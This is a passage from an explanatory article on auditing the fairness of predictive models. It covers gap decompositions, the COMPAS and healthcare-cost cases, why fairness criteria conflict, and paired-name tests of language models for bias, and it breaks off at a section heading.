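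The auditor could also start with B's approval rates and apply A's mix of incomes, which gives 49.5 percent. The difference in income mix then accounts for 9 points of the gap, and unequal approval for 6.5. Neither version is more correct, so an auditor should report both, especially if someone will use the unequal approval component as a measure of discrimination.

The same method can explain why a model makes more errors for one group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write the difference in average error between two populations, 0 and 1, as

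E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Here ℓ is a person's error, Z₀ and Z₁ are each population's average error for people with given inputs, and E₀ and E₁ are averages over the two populations. The first component measures covariate shift and the second measures outcome shift.

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) explains how the split can guide repairs. Its example is a model that predicts hospital readmission and does worse for heart failure patients than for patients in general. If the difference comes mostly from covariate shift, the developer usually retrains the model on existing records, reweighted to resemble those of heart failure patients. If it comes mostly from outcome shift, the developer usually needs new records from heart failure patients to adjust the model.

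Feng and colleagues also divide each of these two components among individual variables by measuring how well a change in each variable explains the changes in error across different kinds of patient. A large contribution from a diagnosis code could mean that the disease is more common in one group or that doctors record it differently. Only investigating the hospital's practices can show which explanation is right. Earlier methods for dividing the components among variables required either a complete causal graph or an assumption about the mathematical form of the relationships. The newer method requires neither, but it needs a lot of data.

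Singh and colleagues replace estimates with yes-or-no tests so that they can work with smaller datasets. They first test whether either kind of shift has raised errors by more than a chosen tolerance in any sufficiently large subgroup. If so, they test whether a change in a few variables could explain the increase, and flag every explanation that the test does not reject. With few records, the test will reject few explanations, so a long list of flagged variables may reflect a weak test more than many causes.

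### Too little data, or the wrong data

A model may also perform badly for group B because the developer had few records of its members. The developer can test this by retraining with progressively more records from B. If B's error rate keeps falling while A's barely changes, further data will probably narrow the gap. If B's error rate levels off well above A's, the model probably needs better inputs for B. When no more records exist, the developer can cut A's records to the number available for B and see whether A's results become as poor as B's.

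Pfohl and colleagues found that scores in the California income data were miscalibrated for people in a small "Other" category of race and ethnicity. Adding race to the model's inputs did not solve the problem, but training a separate model for each group did. The researchers suggest that the model may have fit this category poorly because it contained few people. Outside auditors have to ask the developer to run such tests.

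Selective data are harder to detect, because the missing people are also missing from the audit. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept half of the people with the outcome in one group and a quarter in the other, but 80 percent of the people without the outcome in both groups. Suppose some applicants in each group have a 50 percent chance of repaying a loan. After this selection, their recorded repayment rates would be 38 percent in one group and 24 percent in the other, and an auditor would find an outcome shift that does not exist. A model trained on these records could give scores of 0.38 and 0.24 and appear perfectly calibrated in both groups.

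Weighting and decomposition do not solve this problem, because both use the same distorted records. Different combinations of true repayment rates and selection could produce identical records, so the auditor cannot tell which combination is correct without outside information, such as outcomes for a random sample of applicants or a census that shows who is missing from the records.

### Predicting the wrong thing

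Even with complete and accurate records, a model can produce a disparity if the developer trains it to predict the wrong outcome. In the best-known case, US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programs that gave extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

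The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the program, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. Unusually, the researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and prediction target, so they could trace the cause of the disparity. The algorithm did not use race, but it predicted healthcare costs rather than health.

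| Measure | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Costs the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Costs the following year, top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The scores were well calibrated for cost in both groups, so an auditor who accepted the developer's target would have found little wrong. But Black patients' annual costs were $1,801 lower than those of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so accurate predictions of cost understated Black patients' need for care. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work commitments, to distrust of the health system, and to doctors' treatment of Black patients.

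To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They also trained new algorithms on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The group chosen using chronic conditions still accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the group chosen using total cost.

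Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, write that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share to 46.5 percent. But that figure comes from the simulated replacement of patients, and retraining produced a much smaller increase. Doctors' judgment corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that chose randomly among patients with similar scores.

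The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the researchers and the manufacturer then developed a target that combined costs with health, and it reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure.

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit should record who chose the target, which alternatives they considered and why the target represents the underlying goal. The healthcare case supports them, since the decisive mistake came before anyone trained a model. An auditor can test a target by finding a second measure closer to the purpose of the decision and comparing it across groups among people with the same score. For example, if a lender's model predicts missed payments, the auditor could also check eventual losses, because members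 of B might miss payments more often but repay just as much in the end.

### Features that stand in for a protected attribute

Many proxies carry useful information as well as revealing group membership, so an auditor has to find out why a feature predicts the outcome.

In the earlier example of two neighbourhoods, the north has 800 members of A and 200 of B, and the south has the reverse. If 60 percent of A and 40 percent of B would repay in both places, then 56 percent of all applicants in the north would repay, compared with 44 percent in the south. Within each group, the repayment rate is the same in both neighbourhoods, so neighbourhood predicts repayment only because it is correlated with group membership. A lender that used neighbourhood alone, with a threshold of one half, would refuse everyone in the south, including 80 percent of the creditworthy applicants in B and 20 percent of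 those in A.

Income also carries some information about group membership, but in the earlier example high-income applicants repay far more often within each group. Dropping income would therefore remove information about repayment, unlike dropping neighbourhood, which would remove only information about the group. A developer who drops a feature should retrain the model and test it again, in case other features carry the same information.

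*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a similar procedure for insurance. If a pricing model fails its fairness test, the auditor screens the pricing variables for likely proxies, then repeats the failed test within risk tiers and geographic areas. The insurer can then remove or recalibrate the variable responsible, or retrain the model under a fairness constraint.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

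The neighbourhood and income examples raise the causal question of whether the decision would have been different if the applicant had belonged to the other group. Causal decompositions divide a gap by the ways group membership and decisions can be connected. The direct effect is the change in approval if a person's group changed but their income did not. The indirect effect is the change if their group stayed the same but their income became what it would have been in the other group. The spurious effect comes from factors, such as age, that are associated with group membership and affect approval but are not consequences of membership.

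If the lender considers only income, the direct effect is zero. The 12-point gap is indirect if employer discrimination lowers incomes in B, but spurious if B's members earn less only because they are younger. Reweighting by income removes the gap in either case, so the auditor cannot use it to determine which explanation is right.

A small overall gap can also conceal effects that cancel out. In *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis*, Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues (2024) analyzed 466,566 home loan records from Washington State. Approval rates for Asian and non-Asian applicants differed by only 0.5 percentage points, but the researchers estimated a direct effect of 3 points in favour of non-Asian applicants, largely offset by indirect and spurious effects of 0.9 and 1.7 points in favour of Asian applicants.

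These estimates depend on the strong assumptions that the data include every important factor affecting both the applicant's circumstances and the decision, and that race does not affect the variables the researchers treat as background factors. Kohankhaki and colleagues count the type of loan and whether the owner will live in the property as background factors, but race could affect both through family wealth. They also leave out credit history, so any effect it had could appear as a direct effect of race. The 3-point figure is a good reason to investigate these lenders but does not establish that they discriminated.

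An auditor usually cannot tell from data alone which causal graph is right. Kusner and Loftus note that different graphs can produce the same dataset, so a researcher also needs experiments and expert knowledge. They recommend testing how much the conclusions change under different assumptions about unrecorded factors. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau, Youngmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that searches for the subpopulations where a disparity is largest and the factors that contribute to it there. The program could save an auditor a lot of searching, but the user has to supply the causal graph.

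### How well the stages of an audit hold up

Researchers can rarely check whether an audit found the right cause, because nobody knows the true cause in real data. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, avoided this problem by creating artificial patients with known disparities. They tested a five-stage clinical audit on 16 diseases, with three random cohorts of 12,000 patients for each disease. They examined 15 characteristics, such as income, insurance and race.

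| Stage | Where it held up | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking group sizes | Identified characteristics with too little data | Could not make up for the missing data |
| Measuring gaps | Put the same four socioeconomic characteristics at the top for all 16 diseases | Never found a significant gap by age or sex |
| Finding the cause | Correct in 144 of 144 controlled cases | Correct in 0 of 48 cases with the wrong proxy columns |
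| Correcting the model's outputs | Separate thresholds narrowed the gap in 48 of 48 runs | Recalibration narrowed it in only 19 of 48 |
| Monitoring for later changes | Detected 40 of 48 changes at the main setting | Raised 27 false alarms, all in cohorts from one random seed |

The cause-finding stage uses two probes. The first replaces the disadvantaged group's values for suspected proxies with those of a reference group and measures how much the model's scores change. The second compares the size of prediction errors inside and outside the group, to detect unreliable outcome records. Roy and colleagues compared both results with results from the same data without the added disparity. An auditor of a real hospital has no such data for comparison, so the perfect score in controlled cases is weak evidence of performance in practice.

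In 48 runs where the model caused a disparity, Roy and colleagues gave the first probe unrelated columns. The audit reported no material disparity in 36 runs and attributed the disparity to the outcome records in the other 12. Nothing in the output indicated that the test had failed. In another experiment, they added both a misleading proxy and unreliable records to every run. The audit can report only one cause, and it reported the model in 21 runs and the records in 27.

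The measurement stage depended heavily on the number of patients. The average gap in error rates by age was 11 points, but the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect was 33 points. For 12 of the 15 characteristics, the observed gap was too small for the audit to detect reliably.

Setting a separate decision threshold for each group was the most dependable correction. It reduced the average gap across insurance groups from 51 to 22 points without reducing the model's ability to rank patients. But a hospital needs to know each patient's group to apply the thresholds, which may raise legal and ethical problems. Recalibrating the scores for each group improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs but often widened the gap in error rates. An auditor who checked only calibration could have reported a successful repair and missed the wider gap.

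Roy and colleagues recommend that auditors choose and justify the proxy columns before running the test, and report them with the result. They also recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap beside each measured gap. Readers could then see whether a test that found no disparity was capable of detecting one.

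## Why fairness criteria conflict and how to choose between them

An auditor can measure every gap correctly, find its cause and still not know whether the model is fair. The best-known example is the dispute over the COMPAS recidivism score. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. Its original article reported that the score made mistakes about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate but "in very different ways". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the detailed figures, counting any score above 4 out of 10 as higher-risk.

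| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Higher-risk rating despite no new arrest (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Low-risk rating despite a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of higher-risk ratings that proved correct (precision) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the vendor, replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races, which ProPublica's own precision figures support. Both were right about the numbers, but ProPublica had tested a separation criterion and Northpointe a sufficiency criterion.

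Longer criminal records did not fully explain the gap in false positives. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. She also proved that a tool with equal precision in these two groups could not have had equal error rates.

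### Why equal precision means unequal errors

The proof needs only the counts in a table like the lender's. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates, and PPV its precision. As shares of the whole group, true positives make up p × TPR and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR. Precision is the share of approvals that are true positives, so the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives

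FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

For the lender's group A, this is (0.6 / 0.4) × (80 / 480) × 0.8 = 0.20. For B, it is (0.4 / 0.6) × (120 / 320) × 0.8 = 0.20. Both match the table.

If the lender raises B's precision to A's 85.7 percent and still approves 80 percent of B's creditworthy applicants, the identity gives B a false positive rate of (0.4 / 0.6) × (80 / 480) × 0.8 = 0.089, or 8.9 percent, against A's 20 percent. The lender would have to approve only 53 of the 600 people in B who would default, instead of 120. Equal precision would therefore violate equalized odds, and achieving it would require a much better model for B.

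When base rates differ, a developer can equalise any two of precision, the false positive rate and the false negative rate, but not all three unless the model makes no false positives or identifies no true positives. Equalising precision and one error rate can make the other much worse. Chouldechova calculates that giving Black defendants the same precision and false positive rate as white defendants would raise their false negative rate from 28 to about 70 percent. Chouldechova therefore prefers to let precision differ in some cases.

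### The same conflict in scores

The identity applies to yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar theorem for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They set three conditions: scores must be calibrated within each group, the average score of people who have the outcome must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who do not have it.

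The proof starts from calibration. If 70 percent of the people who score 0.7 repay, and so on for every score, then a group's average score must equal its base rate p. Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of people who would default. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p, so x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y)

For A this becomes x = 1.5(1 − y), and for B, x = 0.67(1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations hold only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means the model predicts perfectly. The other exception is equal base rates, which make the two equations identical. A model can then meet all three conditions, but a bad one can still violate them.

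The lender's two-score model shows the conflict. Its scores are calibrated, and its decisions at a threshold of 0.5 satisfy equalized odds, but creditworthy applicants have an average score of 0.74 in A and 0.61 in B. The theorem makes no assumption about how the scores arise, so it applies to a loan officer who estimates the chances by hand too. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a score that nearly meets all three conditions must be nearly perfect unless the base rates are nearly equal.

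Demographic parity, an independence criterion, also conflicts with the other criteria. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that any two of the three families of criteria conflict when base rates differ. In that case, a score that satisfies both independence and separation carries no information about the outcome, only a perfect score satisfies both separation and sufficiency, and no score satisfies both independence and sufficiency.

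### Why no checklist is complete

Under the theorem that gives the paper its name, passing a finite list of criteria can never certify that a model is fair, even when base rates are equal.

Many fairness criteria compare the average of some quantity in two groups. Demographic parity, for instance, compares approval rates, which are averages of a variable that is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. But two groups can match on any finite number of averages and still differ. For example, the same shares of A and B might score above 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, while many more people in A score above 0.6. Matsui Smola and Smola represent the difference between the groups' data as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space. Each criterion checks one direction in that space, so a finite list of criteria always leaves some directions unchecked. If the groups' data differ at all, a model that passes every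 test on the list will fail some other test.

Under the theorem, any difference between the groups' data counts as possible unfairness, so the model may fail a test of something nobody has reason to care about. The theorem rules out certifying a model as completely fair, but it does not show that every model is unfair in a way that matters. Well-chosen criteria also leave less unchecked. On the COMPAS data, the difference remaining after the best two criteria was too small to measure.

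### How much approximate fairness permits

Few auditors require exact equality, so the size of the compromise matters more than the impossibility. For yes-or-no decisions, Matsui Smola and Smola derive the limit

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (selection gap + error gap) / base rate gap

The selection gap is the difference between the groups' selection rates, and the error gap is the larger of the differences between their true positive rates and between their false positive rates. The left side measures how well the decisions separate people who would repay from people who would default.

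The lender is exactly at this limit. Its true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by 60 points in each group, and (0.12 + 0) / 0.20 = 0.60. To halve the approval gap to 6 points while keeping equalized odds, it must also halve the 60-point difference to 30. It could do this by refusing half of all applicants at random and applying the model to the rest. Approval rates would fall to 28 and 22 percent, and the lender would refuse 60 percent of creditworthy applicants in each group.

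*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) reports more optimistic results. The study used five datasets with 16 outcomes to predict. For each combination of an outcome and a protected attribute, a program searched for a set of people to select such that false positive rates, false negative rates and precision all differed between groups by no more than a small margin. It found one for 29 of the 32 combinations. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) mistakenly cites the study as covering 18 datasets.

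The three failures help explain when the conflict matters. One involved results from a Ukrainian school exam in German, where the base rates were 27 percent for rural students and 9 percent for urban ones. The program succeeded on a US dataset about commuting times, even though base rates differed by up to 21 points across racial groups, because those rates were closer to 50 percent. It also helps to select fewer people and make fewer false positives. Combining attributes makes the task harder because base rates usually differ more across the resulting smaller groups.

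These results show that suitable selections exist, but not that a model could find them, because the program used the true outcomes to pick people, which no real model can do. Bell and colleagues leave the search for models that could make such selections to future work.

A margin in percentage points can also allow a large relative difference. Suppose a better model approved 80 percent of creditworthy applicants and 10 percent of future defaulters in A, compared with 75 percent and 5 percent in B. Precision would be 92 percent in A and 91 percent in B, so all three criteria would hold within 5 points. But a future defaulter in A would be twice as likely to get a loan as one in B.

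### Turning calibrated scores into fair decisions

Applying one threshold to calibrated scores can still violate predictive parity, because the decisions can have unequal precision across groups, as the lender's table showed. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) solves this problem exactly for scores with a finite number of values. It requires groups to have equal precision among approved applicants and equal repayment rates among refused ones.

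Their algorithm finds which pairs of these two rates are achievable in each group, then picks the pair with the smallest loss among those achievable in both. The chosen rule often has to approve some people at random, because no fixed threshold produces the right pair in both groups.

For the lender's two-score model, the most accurate solution is to approve a random 160 of the low-scoring applicants in A and refuse a random 160 of the high-scoring applicants in B. No rule based on these scores can raise B's precision above 72.7 percent or lower the repayment rate among A's refused applicants below 27.3 percent, and this solution reaches both limits.

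| | A now | B now | A with sufficiency | B with sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 56% | 44% | 72% | 28% |
| Precision | 85.7% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Refused applicants who would repay | 27.3% | 14.3% | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 87% | 51% |

The lender would satisfy sufficiency by refusing nearly half of B's creditworthy applicants, and its overall accuracy would fall from 80 to 72.7 percent.

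Benger and Ligett found a milder version of this effect in US credit scores. Decision accuracy fell only from 88.2 to 86.8 percent. Precision for Black applicants rose from 79 to 91 percent, matching the figure for white applicants, but the share of refused Black applicants who would have repaid rose from 13 to 23 percent. These figures imply that the approval rate for Black applicants fell by roughly 15 points, while the rate for white applicants changed much less.

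Sufficiency still has a good argument for it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score means different things in two groups, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with that score differently depending on their group. This is a reason to require calibrated scores, but a much weaker reason to equalise the precision of decisions, at least in lending, where equal precision may harm creditworthy members of the poorer group.

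### Who bears the errors

Dai and Xiao argue against choosing a single criterion because each expresses a different moral view, and dropping one leaves the people who hold that view unrepresented. This is a good reason to report several criteria, but a lender still has to settle on one set of decisions, and a company that reports ten results can advertise only the one it passes. An auditor should therefore report the conflicting results and state in advance which criterion will take precedence.

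The most direct way to choose a criterion is to ask whom each mistake harms. When a high score leads to punishment, a false positive harms the person wrongly labelled dangerous, which supports comparing false positive rates across groups. When a high score brings help, such as extra tutoring, Bell and colleagues favour comparing false negative rates, because these measure the share of people who needed help but didn't get it. In lending, the clearest harm is refusing a creditworthy applicant, so equal opportunity is a natural choice.

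Critics reply that even the best predictor usually has unequal error rates across groups, so equalising those rates can mean approving one applicant and refusing another who is equally likely to repay. But the refused applicant suffers the same loss whatever caused the gap in error rates, and better information about the group with more errors can narrow that gap without treating equally risky applicants differently.

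It is harder to agree on how serious each harm is than on what the harms are. Chouldechova cites estimates that, in criminal justice, releasing someone who reoffends is between 2.6 and 15 or more times as serious as wrongly rating someone high-risk. A range that wide could justify very different thresholds, and a defendant held in jail would probably put the ratio lower than a prosecutor would. An auditor should say whose estimate the audit uses and test whether the conclusion holds under a different one.

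### Whether the recorded outcome is reliable

Tests of separation and sufficiency both rely on the recorded outcome being correct, but COMPAS predicts arrests, which partly reflect police attention. Chouldechova notes that US police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015.

Processing errors can also affect some criteria more than others. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in preparing the data inflated the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The false positive and false negative rates barely changed, because ProPublica calculated each only among people with the same outcome. Precision did change, because it covers everyone rated higher-risk, whether or not they were rearrested. With the published error rates and the corrected base rate, Chouldechova's identity puts the overall precision of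 a higher-risk rating at about 52 percent instead of 61.

An auditor who distrusts the outcome can use demographic parity, which does not use it, but this criterion also ignores any useful information in the outcome. To approve 50 percent of each group, the lender would have to refuse 60 more high-scoring applicants in A, about 51 of whom would repay. It would also have to approve 60 more low-scoring applicants in B, about 51 of whom would default and could end up with debts they cannot pay.

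This objection is strong against requiring equal approval rates, but weaker against treating a gap in those rates as a warning. A lender can be required to explain the gap without being required to close it regardless of the consequences. Finding a better outcome to measure is often more productive than giving up on outcomes altogether, as the healthcare algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness showed.

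### What the law tests

An organisation may have little choice about its first criterion. Where disparate-impact law applies, the auditor has to compare selection rates, and the lender's impact ratio of 0.786 needs an explanation even though its error rates are equal across groups.

A legal test is a poor guide to fairness in general because it varies between places and can change suddenly. The US rules on lending and hiring both changed in 2026 without any change in the models they govern. Compliance is still mandatory, so it makes sense to treat the legal test as a minimum and report its result separately from the judgment about fairness.

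The law may also restrict how a fairness violation can be fixed. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) shows that meeting the usual fairness criteria generally requires race-specific thresholds. A lender that used them would treat applicants with the same score differently because of their race, which could itself be unlawful.

*Legally grounded fairness objectives* (2020) weighs several criteria together by using legal costs to estimate the social cost of violating each one. It then chooses the pair of group thresholds with the lowest total cost. This makes the weights explicit, but a harm for which no court awards damages would get no weight. Many people at risk from a medical model, for example, belong to groups that no discrimination law mentions.

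### One threshold for everyone

Another school of thought rejects parity between groups as a goal and asks the decision-maker to apply the same standard to everyone. If a repaid loan earns the lender a gain g and a default costs it a loss l, a loan to someone with repayment probability r is worthwhile on average when

r > l / (g + l)

The threshold depends only on the gain and the loss, so it is the same for A and B, and no one is refused a loan while someone less likely to repay gets one. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) calls this single-threshold fairness and points out that it maximises utility within each group as well as overall.

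The result depends on good scores and an acceptable definition of utility. If a default costs the lender twice what a repaid loan earns, the threshold is 0.67, and the lender approves the high-scoring applicants in both groups. If a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, the threshold rises to 0.75, and the lender approves 560 people in A and nobody in B. The 440 high-scoring applicants in B all score 0.727, but some may be much more likely to repay than that. A lender that never collected the information to tell them apart would refuse them all and still satisfy the criterion.

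Defenders of a single threshold can reply that the lender should improve the score and include applicants' losses in the utility. That would answer much of the objection, but the lender would then make most of the moral choices before setting the threshold. An auditor who accepts a single threshold should therefore examine which inputs the lender could have used and whose gains and losses it counted.

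### Changing what the decision does

A disparity in errors matters in proportion to what follows from an error. Chouldechova shows this for a policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer penalty and everyone else a shorter one. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference between the groups is

(longer penalty − shorter penalty) × difference in false positive rates

With ProPublica's figures, the second factor is 21.4 percentage points. If a higher-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, Black defendants without a new arrest serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants without one. If it adds 3 months, the difference is less than three weeks. Some courts instead use risk tools to direct people to support, so a high rating there may be a benefit.

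Lowering the stakes of a decision reduces the harm without changing the model, and it helps everyone the model misjudges. The lender could offer refused applicants a smaller first loan or a second review with more documents. If the second review approved half of the creditworthy applicants the model had refused, the true positive rate would rise from 80 to 90 percent in both groups.

This approach does not suit every decision. An employer with one vacancy, for example, can only hire or reject each applicant. Organizations can also use softer consequences as an excuse to keep a biased tool, so the auditor should continue to report the error rates. But a court or lender can often change its policy faster than a vendor can rebuild a model.

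### Equality by making people worse off

A fairness metric can improve because one group does better or because another does worse. Philosophers call the second case levelling down. For example, a lender that rejected every applicant would satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds.

Less absurd versions are a real risk. Among creditworthy applicants, the lender approves 65 percent of women in B, 70 percent of men in A, 90 percent of women in A and 95 percent of men in B. It could achieve perfect equal opportunity by lowering every rate to 65 percent, but it would then refuse another 150 creditworthy people without lending to any more women in B.

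Matsui Smola and Smola found a statistical form of levelling down on three standard datasets, including COMPAS. They looked for the most informative decisions that satisfied equalized odds exactly. In all 30 tests, these decisions were already as informative as possible for the group that was harder to predict. Only decisions about the other group could have been more informative, so exact equality reduced accuracy for that group without improving it for the harder-to-predict group. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) proves that an optimal rule can sometimes select the people below a cutoff instead of those above it. In lending, such a rule would approve a group's least creditworthy applicants and refuse its best. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* also identifies cases where constraints meant to increase fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

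Egalitarians can reply that some benefits are competitive. If 100 people compete for 10 jobs, an unfairly favoured group must lose places for anyone else to gain them, and that loss is no objection to the repair. Loans are different, because approving one applicant doesn't necessarily require refusing another. In such cases, an auditor should compare each group's rate before and after a repair, and reject any repair that narrows the gap without helping anyone.

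### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Some disparities are avoidable because many models predict about equally well. Dai and Xiao call this collection of near-optimal models the Rashomon set, and note that algorithms can now list them in minutes for certain types of model. A developer can often swap one model for a fairer one with little or no loss of accuracy. Bell and colleagues cite work by Rodolfa and colleagues on four public-policy problems, which found models with fairer false negative rates that were no less precise.

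To search for such a model, the developer trains many candidates with different inputs, settings and random seeds, discards those whose accuracy on held-out records falls more than a small preset amount below the best, and compares the disparities of the rest. The developer then needs to test the model with the smallest disparity on fresh records, because the smallest disparity among hundreds of models will be partly due to chance.

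The impossibility theorems apply to every model the search considers. If base rates differ, no imperfect model will have equal precision and equal error rates across groups. The search can only show how much of a particular disparity is unnecessary. A failed search is weak evidence that no better model exists, since the developer chose which inputs and methods to try. A successful search is much more informative, because the lender can no longer defend the disparity as necessary for accurate prediction.

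### A choice for the lender

Equal opportunity is the best main criterion for the lender because refusing a creditworthy applicant is the mistake that most clearly harms the applicant, and repayment is a more reliable outcome than arrest. This assumes the lender has outcomes for a random sample of refused applicants. Without them, the auditor would have to rely mainly on approval rates.

Before looking at the results, the auditor decides that no large subgroup's true positive rate may be more than 5 points below the overall rate of 80 percent. Groups A and B both pass at 80 percent, but women in B fail at 65 percent and men in A fail at 70 percent, so the lender fails the audit.

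The other criteria affect what the auditor reports and recommends. The false positive rate is 20 percent in both groups, so the same share of future defaulters gets loans in each. The auditor sends the lender's lawyers the impact ratio of 0.786, along with the evidence on income that may explain it. The auditor also reports the 13-point gap in precision but does not ask the lender to close it, because the most accurate way to satisfy sufficiency would mean refusing another 160 high-scoring applicants in B.

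The lender then searches for a model of similar accuracy that approves at least 20 more of the creditworthy women in B and 15 more of the creditworthy men in A, without lowering the rates for women in A or men in B. If it finds none, it can give a second review to every refused applicant with a borderline score. This does not require different rules for different groups.

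## Testing language models with matched applications

The lender's model has one use, so an auditor can count its decisions about real applicants. A general-purpose language model has no comparable record, because different companies use it with their own instructions for tasks such as shortlisting job candidates, assessing loans and advising patients. Approval rates from one use reveal little about the others. The auditor can instead write applications and check whether the model's answer changes with the applicant's apparent group. In a paired test, the applications are alike except for a cue to a protected attribute, such as the applicant's name.

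Economists first used this method on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises two of the best-known experiments. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that résumés with distinctively white names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported a gap of 1.6 percentage points after sending about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies.

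### Designing a paired test

The auditor starts with base profiles that carry no sign of group membership and adds a cue to each, usually a name. Each group needs several names, because a single name may have associations of its own. The auditor then asks the model for a yes-or-no decision, a rating, a salary or a ranking of several applicants. The format should match the way an organisation will use the model.

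Suppose a lender gives a language model 1,000 loan applications, each once with a name common in A and once with a name common in B. In 40 pairs the model approves only the A version, and in 25 it approves only the B version. The gap is (40 − 25) / 1,000 = 1.5 percentage points. The standard significance test for such data, McNemar's test, uses only the 65 pairs with different answers:

(|40 − 25| − 1)² / (40 + 25) = 3.0

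A result above 3.84 would be significant at the 5 percent level, so chance could explain this gap.

Some of the 65 differences may have nothing to do with names. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same application can get different answers. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in clinical decisions. They ran each of 16 invented patient cases ten times, unchanged, and compared every pair of runs. The main model's decisions differed in 8.7 percent of comparisons, ranging from 2.2 percent for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9 percent for urging caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, this rate, which the researchers call the instability floor, ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. Lowering the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero removed all disagreement in three of the four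 models run locally, but a model hosted by an outside company still gave inconsistent decisions.

Many audits report a flip rate, the share of pairs in which the answer changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this is a poor measure of bias. If changing the name changes the probability of approval by δ, then

expected flip rate = average of the two floors + δ²

Suppose the model approves an application 50 percent of the time with the first name and 60 percent with the second. Two runs with the same name would give different answers 50 percent of the time for the first name and 48 percent for the second, an average of 49 percent. Swapping the names would change the answer 50 percent of the time, so a 10-point bias adds only one point to the flip rate. The gap in approval rates shows the full 10 points, but it can miss effects that cancel out, such as when a name helps applicants for one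 job and hurts them for another.

Instability also means that an auditor needs more data. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-percentage-point gap, the auditor needs about 4,700 independent pairs if the two applications in a pair get different answers 6 percent of the time, and about 19,000 if they do 24 percent of the time.

### What the test measures

A paired test measures how a cue changes the model's answer, which is different from measuring whether real applicants in each group have equal outcomes. In the earlier income example, the lender considers only income and approves 56 percent of A and 44 percent of B. Swapping names would not change its decisions, so it would pass a paired test while violating demographic parity. Suppose instead that a name common in B raises the approval rate by 12 points at every income level. The lender would then approve 56 percent of each group and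 satisfy demographic parity, but a paired test would show a 12-point bias in favour of B.

Changing the name on an application also leaves the applicant's schooling and income fixed, though these might have differed if the person had been born into the other group. The test therefore provides evidence about the direct effect of group membership, but not about its indirect effects through a person's circumstances. It also doesn't show whether the decisions are good, since a model that approved every application would pass.

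### A reversal between model generations

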